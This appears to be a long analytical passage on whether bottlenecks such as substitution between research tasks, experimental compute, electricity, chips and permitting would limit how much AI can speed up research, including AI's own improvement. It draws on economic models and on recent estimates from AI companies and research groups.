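AI also has to be cheap for automation to speed up research much. In one of his examples, machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending. At σ = 0.5, this means a dollar spent on machines gets four times as much done as a dollar spent on researchers. If machines then take over the remaining tasks with the same advantage, progress is only 2.25 times as fast. If machines were barely cheaper than people, full automation would bring almost no gain. This example assumes a laboratory with a fixed budget and fixed prices, whereas investment can keep adding machines in the growth models where full automation leads to an explosion.

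### How long the faster progress lasts

These multiples apply to the rate of progress just after AI improves. Later progress depends on φ. Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year, φ is one half, and AI raises the rate to 4.5%. If neither the budget nor the AI changes after that, the rate falls as ideas get harder to find. After about 55 years, it is back to 2%, and the technology is five times as good as at the start. Without AI, the rate would have fallen to 1.3% by then, and the technology would be 2.4 times as good as at the start.

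Speed-ups far below tenfold can still matter a lot. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with roughly 15 times at the old rate. This calculation assumes that the higher rate lasts for all 150 years. If φ is below 1, a one-off improvement in AI would not sustain that rate. AI would have to keep improving, or research budgets would have to grow faster than they do now. A speed-up in one field also does less for the economy if other fields stay slow, a problem Jones calls the double bottleneck.

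### Evidence from teams

The ceilings vary so much with σ that the evidence for 0.5 matters. Estimates for capital and labour in the wider economy do not show how research tasks combine. The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who fitted this kind of production function separately to hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. At that value the function is a harmonic mean, so the weaker member of a team counts for more than the stronger.

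Ahmadpoor and Jones compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines. Jones argues that the same principle applies to both. But co-authors can often cover for each other, so σ between separate tasks, such as framing a hypothesis and running an assay, could be lower than σ between co-authors. The estimate for co-authors could also be too low, for instance if eminent researchers save their best ideas for projects with equally eminent partners. And no two scientists differ as much in productivity as a scientist and an infinitely productive machine, and the example of the accountants and bricklayers showed that σ can change a lot when one input grows enormously. The study is good evidence that σ in research is below 1, but weaker evidence that it would be 0.5 for AI.

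### Evidence from computing

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives σ = 0.5 exactly. Suppose a program spends 90 seconds calculating and 10 seconds reading from a disk. Making the calculations instant cuts the run from 100 seconds to 10, a tenfold speed-up, and no processor can do better. The times of the steps add up, so the program's overall speed is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its steps.

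When the steps of a research project follow one another, saving time on one step does not speed up the others. If AI makes instant the steps that take up a share s of the project's time, the maximum speedup is therefore 1/(1 − s), with an exponent of 1. For example, if those steps take a third of the time, the project runs 1.5 times as fast. An exponent of 2 would give a speedup of 2.25, but reaching it would require extra staff or equipment to make the remaining steps 1.5 times as fast too.

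Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but researchers can change the steps they use. A chemist with unlimited computing might simulate a thousand compounds and make only the best five, where the project would previously have required making fifty. Because simulation replaces some of the lab work, the speedup can exceed the limit calculated from the original steps.

Benjamin Jones also considers what happened when computers took over part of economists' work. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Statistical analysis is a large part of economics, yet he sees no comparable jump in how fast economists learn about the economy. He makes the same point about astronomers, who have superb telescopes and still struggle with dark matter. He also applies it to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes,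 which speeds up only one part of drug design. In the 2026 talk, Jones concedes that progress in economics is hard to measure.

The history of computing in economics counts against σ of 1 or more, but it cannot show whether the true value is 0.3 or 0.75. The relevant share is what economists spent on calculation before they had computers, when they ran small regressions or none at all rather than devoting a lifetime to a large one. If calculation took a tenth of their budgets, making it free would have sped up progress by 16% at σ = 0.3, by 23% at σ = 0.5 and by 52% at σ = 0.75. Nobody could tell these apart without a good measure of progress. At σ = 1, however, the hundred-billion-fold rise in computing speed since the Second World War would have made progress about 13 times as fast. Economists would probably have noticed that, unless their questions became much harder over the same period.

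### New tasks and costly mistakes

Computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Benjamin Jones takes this case from a published response to the paper, written by Bronwyn Hall, an economist who studies innovation (Hall (2025), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"*). One explanation he draws from Hall's discussion is that new tools create new work for people. When a detector records far more collisions, for example, physicists have to decide which ones to keep and how to analyse them.

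This affects the share of tasks that AI does, which matters as much in the model as σ. Suppose AI takes over half of researchers' tasks, but checking and directing it creates new work equal to a fifth of what they did before. People then have 70% as much work as before, not 50%, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 drops from 9 to 4.6. The history of particle physics suggests that forecasters should not just subtract the existing tasks that AI can do. That history does not provide an estimate of σ, because people could keep a large share of the work whether tasks were strong or weak complements.

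Jones proposes a quick test for other fields, asking whether one failed task would ruin the whole project, as in Kremer's O-ring model. If it would, σ is at most 1, which rules out easy substitution. But the test does not establish that σ is 0.5, or even that there is a ceiling, since there is none when σ is exactly 1.

Bottlenecks help explain why AI's exam results can be misleading. A score of 98% is an average over many questions, so a wrong answer loses only the marks for that question. In a research project, the other 2% may include an error that makes the whole project fail. Laboratories will therefore assign people to check AI's work, which is a new human task. Jones suggests that AI could take over a larger share of research if it could verify its own results.

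### Measuring σ directly

To estimate σ for AI, Jones recommends breaking a research job into tasks, changing how well each one is done, and measuring the effect on the final result. PaperBench, a 2025 test, has done the first step by dividing the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best AI system at the time completed 21% of the replication work. Such a test can track the share of tasks that AI can do as models improve, but researchers can use it to estimate σ only if they also vary how well the tasks are done.

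AI research is the field where economists have come closest to measuring how well thinking can replace a physical input. Some models assume a value for the elasticity of substitution (σ), as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does in taking σ between research tasks to be below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between computing power and researchers' work. It finds that the two are strong substitutes in one version of its model, but that σ is close to 0 in another version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

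## Computing power as a limit on AI research

AI research needs people with ideas, data and chips, but no cell cultures or years of following patients. If AI can replace the people, computing power is the main physical input left. It is therefore central to the dispute over a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes wide disagreement among experts. Some expect several years of progress in one year, while others expect progress to speed up at first, until scarce computing power or harder-to-find ideas stop the feedback loop.

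### Why automated researchers would wait

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model's design or training will help, so they usually compare a model trained with the change to one trained without it. Experimental compute is the computing power used for these tests, as opposed to training or running the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training runs of its models took the other 10%.

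Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments, and each test occupies 1,000 of them for a week. The laboratory can run ten tests a week, or 520 a year, even if a million automated researchers propose a million changes in a day. The researchers could get more from the chips by picking the most promising ideas, testing them on smaller models, writing more efficient code and stopping failed tests early. If all this cut the computing power needed per test to a tenth, the laboratory could run 5,200 tests a year. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and computing power depends on how far such savings can go.

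Automated researchers also run on chips, so they use computing power that could otherwise run the experiments they propose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### One data set, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, bases its two conflicting estimates of σ on the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are substitutes. On this reading of the data, σ is about 2.6.

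In their other version, the key input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same spending figures can support both answers. It first spends $10 million each on staff and computing, and later spends $20 million on staff and $60 million on computing. Over that time, wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls by three-quarters, and the largest models come to need 40 times as many calculations.

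- Counted in calculations, computing is four times cheaper, and the laboratory uses 12 times as much of it per employee. That gives a σ of about 1.8.
- Counted in frontier-sized experiments, computing is ten times dearer, and the laboratory runs 70% fewer experiments per employee. That gives a σ of about 0.5.

The choice matters because Whitfill and Wu also work out when software alone could set off an explosion, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and computing power stays fixed. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if φ, the effect of existing technology on further progress, is above 1. But then a human research team of constant size would eventually have caused an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, φ can be lower, but the sum of φ and λ (lambda) has to exceed 1, where λ measures how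 much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. For example, with φ at 0.6 and λ at 0.5, there is an explosion if σ is 2.6 and none if σ is close to 0.

The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and is far from the estimate of 90% for experiments in the same year. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job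 advertisements and salary websites.

One result counts against the estimate of 2.6. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left the estimate of σ unchanged, but the estimate fell to about zero. This low estimate is imprecise, and values up to about 0.7 also fit the data if the larger of its two standard errors is used.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If σ is low, doubling only the plentiful input would add little, while doubling both would add much more.

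### Forethought's case for a weaker limit

The research group Forethought accepts that computing power could limit AI research but doubts it would do so early. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the CES function and gives researchers' work and computing power equal weight. The table shows how much faster AI software would improve if researchers' work increased but computing power did not.

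| σ | Work increases 1,000 times | Work increases without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 32 times | Unlimited |

If σ is about 0.7, the value Oberfield and Raval found for US factories, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Forethought considers a limit below tenfold implausible because such researchers could do so much to improve experiments and code. It expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept a lower limit.

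Forethought also objects to using factory data at all, because the data come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold. But σ could be either higher or lower for a much larger change, as the example of the accountants and bricklayers showed.

Forethought also argues that σ rises over time, because people invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days, but they would still have to test any new research method in experiments. Forethought adds that, in principle, AI researchers could do an experiment's calculations "in their heads", but concedes that this is impractical. It also would not save any computing power, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips.

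Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, better judgement would speed up progress a lot even with today's computing power. But the answers are guesses, and they do not show how much more progress would speed up if researchers were better than the best humans.

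If more efficient algorithms produce the same result with half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. This would loosen the limit during an intelligence explosion, unless experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. It also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen.

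This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments did not limit the pace of progress in that decade. In the recent data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, so people may have been the scarce input. Once AI removes that shortage, experiments could become the bottleneck, just as batteries did when the other parts of a car improved.

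There is also evidence that some algorithmic improvements help mainly large models, so small tests miss part of their benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that improved algorithms cut the computing power needed for the main phase of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute times the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of training compute has no effect. With training compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips, so the final training run is the bottleneck even if experiments need no computing power.

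Forethought's last argument is that there are many ways to improve AI, such as better data or better software around an existing model, and only one of them has to avoid being limited by computing power. This is plausible, since some surely need less computing power than others. But each can also run out of room for improvement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that code using 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

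Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines one as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in under a year, with no new hardware. Even with σ at 0.83, the bottom of its expected range, a thousandfold increase in researchers' work speeds up progress tenfold, compared with 32-fold if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much work, the gap widens to 20-fold compared with 316-fold.

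### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one, a measure that already reflects any shortage of computing power. By their definition, acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of people and chips stays the same.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The threshold then follows in three steps:

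1. Across past models, one more point has taken about 15% more training compute. If better algorithms are as useful as more chips, algorithms that are about 15% more efficient also add one point.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. To keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find, effort has therefore had to grow as fast as efficiency, by about 15% for each point.
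3. If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15% more productive, AI itself supplies the extra effort. Above 15%, progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

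The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a staff survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes it. If the true gain were 1.5 times, the estimate would be about 2.5% per point. The fourfold figure also covers only the work people do. If that work counts for half of research effort and experimental compute for the rest, a fourfold gain only doubles research effort, and the estimate would be about 4% per point.

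The threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, and that better data may account for most of that progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In their formula, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23%.

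The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. Early language models did nothing for AI research, but recent ones write much of the code. The figure could later fall if a scarce input made each further gain in capability speed up research less.

### Evidence from inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that AI agents help the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these gains because research has "many potential bottlenecks". People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

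Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported success rates for different kinds of work. When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the researchers who used agents most ran up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

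These rates show that human work is still a bottleneck at OpenAI, though a shrinking one. If agents took over 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go at most 1.85 times as fast. The true share agents could take over is probably lower, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Agents did best at watching training runs, which does little to ease the limit on computing power. It saves a person's time, but the run takes just as long unless the agent spots a failure early. More efficient code for running models would free chips for experiments, but agents still usually fail at writing it.

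METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

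METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far against an early limit from computing power, but outsiders cannot check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also applies to a company that keeps adding chips, so it does not show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

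If making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of progress, as the figures below imply, this suggests that computing power already limits much of the gain from AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if research alone doubled the pace at which they improve, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, that requires four to nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

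If the gain rose from four times in the spring to 12 times in the autumn, as staff reported, it grew by more than 15% per point unless the models improved by over seven points in between. If researchers' work counts for only half of research effort, that cut-off falls to between three and four points. Both gains are employees' guesses, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic has crossed the 15% threshold, but it shows how quickly the 9% estimate could go out of date.

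Cotra's calculation would not work with a low σ. If σ were 0.5 and researchers' work and compute had equal weights, no amount of extra work could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast. Either σ is higher, or researchers' work counts for more than half, or Anthropic also increased its experimental compute faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the third explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that does not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. A company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have many more ideas ready to test.

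Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles researchers' output and Anthropic doubles experimental compute, progress doubles. Without the extra chips, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for progress to double. Counting the extra chips' contribution separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts, and the company may have been unable to get enough chips to keep up with its researchers' output.

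## Electricity, chips, machines and land

A shortage of an accumulable input, such as chips, lasts until companies can build the factories to make more. Land is a fixed input, so higher prices don't create more of it, and a shortage lasts until people find ways to manage with less.

Suppose every other input in the economy grows a hundredfold, while one input that starts at 5% of all costs stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, output rises by a factor of 100^0.95, or about 79. If σ is 0.5, output rises by a factor of only about 17, the weighted harmonic mean 1/(0.95/100 + 0.05).

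| σ | All else grows 10 times | All else grows 100 times | All else grows without limit | Fixed input's cost share at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 times | 79 times | Unlimited | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times | 84% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 times | 3.6 times | 3.6 times | Almost 100% |

An input with a small share of costs can therefore take away most of a very large gain, but much less of a smaller one. When all other inputs grow tenfold and σ is 0.5, output still rises almost sevenfold.

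If the same input grows by 30% a year and σ = 0.5, output reaches about 76 times its old level after ten years. It reaches the full hundredfold after about 18 years, when the shortage ends. If the input grows by 10% a year, output is 35 times its old level after ten years, and it takes 48 years to reach the full gain and end the shortage.

Which inputs count as fixed depends on the period. Over six months, the world's supply of transformers is almost as fixed as its land. Over ten years, manufacturers can build many new transformer factories. Technology can also make a fixed input more productive. If inventions make each hectare as useful as two, output in the σ = 0.5 case rises 29-fold instead of 17-fold.

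In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) accept that some resource must eventually stop growth. They judge it "unlikely" that this will happen early enough to keep the world economy from growing by 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. They name land, energy and capital as the most plausible candidates for such a limit. As of 2026, electricity and chips are the candidates with the most evidence.

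### How much electricity AI needs

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about as much as 46 million US households use in a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand. Estimates of current use vary widely. Our World in Data compares the IEA's figure with the Energy Institute's 788 TWh, which is based on a different method and includes cryptocurrency mining.

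Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects the power use of AI-focused centres to triple by 2030. Each AI task needs less and less energy, but more people are using AI, and agents use far more power than short chats do.

Extrapolating recent trends gives a much higher figure. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that AI data centres in the US alone could demand 100 gigawatts (GW) by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of US industry drew in 2025. Used continuously, 100 GW comes to 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. The IEA's projection therefore implies that recent growth will slow.

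### Whether buyers can simply pay more

Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably generate enough power, because energy costs little compared with hardware. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford to run them. US generation has not grown for decades, but neither had demand, and the inflation-adjusted price of electricity has stayed roughly flat since 2000.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If a similar site in the US ran at full power for five years and paid 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, near the bottom of the range of US prices since 2000, its computing equipment would use roughly $1.1 billion of electricity. That is about 15% of the combined cost of the data centre and the electricity. Cooling would add to this, though large customers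 often pay less than 15 cents. If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost about 15% more.

Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately assumed a much larger energy bill of $30,000 over three years for a chip that also costs $30,000. Even then, doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computing by only 50%.

If the equipment at the imaginary site is obsolete after five years, one year without electricity wastes a fifth of the $6.4 billion. That loss, about $1.3 billion, is more than the site's electricity bill for all five years. Developers therefore have good reason to pay several times the normal price for power that arrives a year sooner.

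A developer who bids more for a gas turbine moves up the queue and pushes other buyers back, without adding to the supply. *The IEA Weighs in* (2026), a summary of the agency's latest AI report, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers are expanding existing factories modestly and building few new ones, to avoid being left with too much capacity. Eco-Business reported in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* that orders of gas turbines for data centres rose by 70% in 2025. With a five-year lead time, a buyer who joins the queue in late 2026 can expect a turbine in about 2031.

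The IEA also reports that planning offices and grid operators cannot keep up with the number of proposed data centres, which delays connections and other approvals. The shortage is more of wires, equipment and officials' time than of energy, since the extra 465 TWh a year that data centres may use by 2030 is only about 1.5% of the electricity the world will consume by then.

Both sides are therefore partly right. High prices should get the needed power stations built over a decade. But over the next two or three years, spending more mostly changes who gets the equipment that factories can already make, and a shortage of power can hold back AI even where power is a small part of the cost.

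### Ways round the grid

Many US developers plan to generate power on site with natural gas instead of waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140 MW data centre into service this way in 122 days, but few others have been nearly as fast. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, nearly all of it in the US. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to supply data centres by 2030.

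Generating power from gas on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but developers must still wait for turbines. An AI data centre's power use can also swing widely, faster than a gas plant can comfortably follow. Batteries smooth these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Batteries also make solar power more useful, but Ostrovsky notes that they run down after a few hours, so they cannot power a data centre through several dark days.

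Nuclear power will take longer. Data centre operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. These agreements are evidence of demand, but the reactors have not been built.

A cheaper remedy is to use the existing grid better. Grid operators have to build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the capacity stands idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those peaks. That cut equals about 22 hours a year of complete shutdown. The extra 76 GW would cover most of the 100 GW in the trend forecast without a new power station. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already do this if it were easy. Interrupting a training run leaves very expensive chips idle, and the engineering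 problems remain unsolved.

Power supply also limits the size of a single site. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, and training a leading model could take 10 GW by 2030 if trends continue. Companies could get round this limit by linking several sites with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them.

### Permits and local opposition

Building data centres quickly can harm people who live nearby. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI's gas turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby districts after the company installed them. Many residents elsewhere also blame data centres for their electricity bills, but the evidence is mixed. States with the most data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. In early 2026, however, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic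 and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres.

The IEA reports that public concern about AI has grown, and that data centres have become a focus of worries about energy prices and the environment. A developer refused by one town can try another, so a few refusals would delay construction and rule out some convenient sites more than they would reduce total capacity. Refusals would limit capacity more if they spread to most places with good grid connections, which are already scarce.

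Complying with national rules can take longer than construction. Reviews under the US National Environmental Policy Act took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, expected these reviews to delay chip factories less in the political climate of the time. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money to build, so the waits for permits and funding overlap.

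### Chips and the memory inside them

Chip supply is growing much faster than power supply. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about a hundredfold in five years. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect buyers being between two generations of Nvidia chips.

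The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster still. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that it grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did nearly 80% more. Counting chips, or even calculations, would therefore have understated how fast the shortage was easing for companies that run agents. Experiments in AI research did not necessarily become cheaper at the same rate, because training a model uses a chip differently.

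An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an advanced form of packaging that joins the two, and a shortage of any of these limits production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. AI companies can get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, who still buy most of them. Almost no other buyers of the memory and packaging are left to outbid, so making more AI chips requires more factories for both.

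Such a limit can move quickly, as it has in chip packaging. According to industry estimates that Epoch AI collected, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. AI companies still used almost all of that capacity, because demand had grown just as fast.

A component's share of the cost of a chip is only a rough guide to whether it is limiting production. One would expect the share to rise when a component is scarce and other parts can't replace it. Memory fits this pattern, rising from 52% to 63% of spending on components between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But packaging was just as scarce, and its share fell from 19% to 15%. Newer chips also carry more memory, which raises memory's share even if its price stays the same.

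High-end memory has a lead time of one to two years. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many chips manufacturers could make from projected memory shipments. They found that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's best models, or billions running cheaper ones. Some of those chips will be used later if data centres are not ready in time. But even with a severe memory shortage, the digital workforce could still outnumber US office workers.

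### Plenty of power, too few chips

Electricity is less of a constraint on AI in China than in the US. China's rapid construction of power stations could help it narrow the gap in AI, as Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat these could remove, and combined that with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as their central estimate for Horinger, and about eight times as much as the top of the range. Of the other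 Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

US export controls prevent Huawei from buying the best chips and the means to make them. Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these leads give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. As China makes more memory, Huawei's weaker chips become the tighter limit.

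About 72% of the computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This suggests that electricity has not been the main limit on AI so far. If it had been, China, which has power to spare, should have had a larger share. But export controls also restrict China's access to chips, which weakens this evidence, and the shares can't show what will limit the US once it has several times as many chips to power.

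### Longer waits for larger projects

As companies spend more on computing, they run into inputs that take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a single company would wait for these inputs at each level of investment.

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
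| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold increase would pay off, so Epoch AI expects them to go in steps. They invest ten times as much as before, wait until the new model is on sale, and check the revenue before deciding on the next tenfold increase. Because each step starts after the previous one has finished, the waits add up and lower the growth rate. If investors ordered everything at once, the wait would only postpone growth by a few years. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025. If that kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion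 by about 2030. Allowing for lengthening waits, Epoch AI estimated 2035.

The slowdown that Epoch AI expected "soon" had not reached the leading companies by November 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of this growth may reflect higher prices, or these companies getting a larger share of the same chips, so it does not prove that the waits have stopped mattering. But it suggests that investors were willing to commit to the next step before seeing the full results of the last. The IEA reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned 75% more for 2026.

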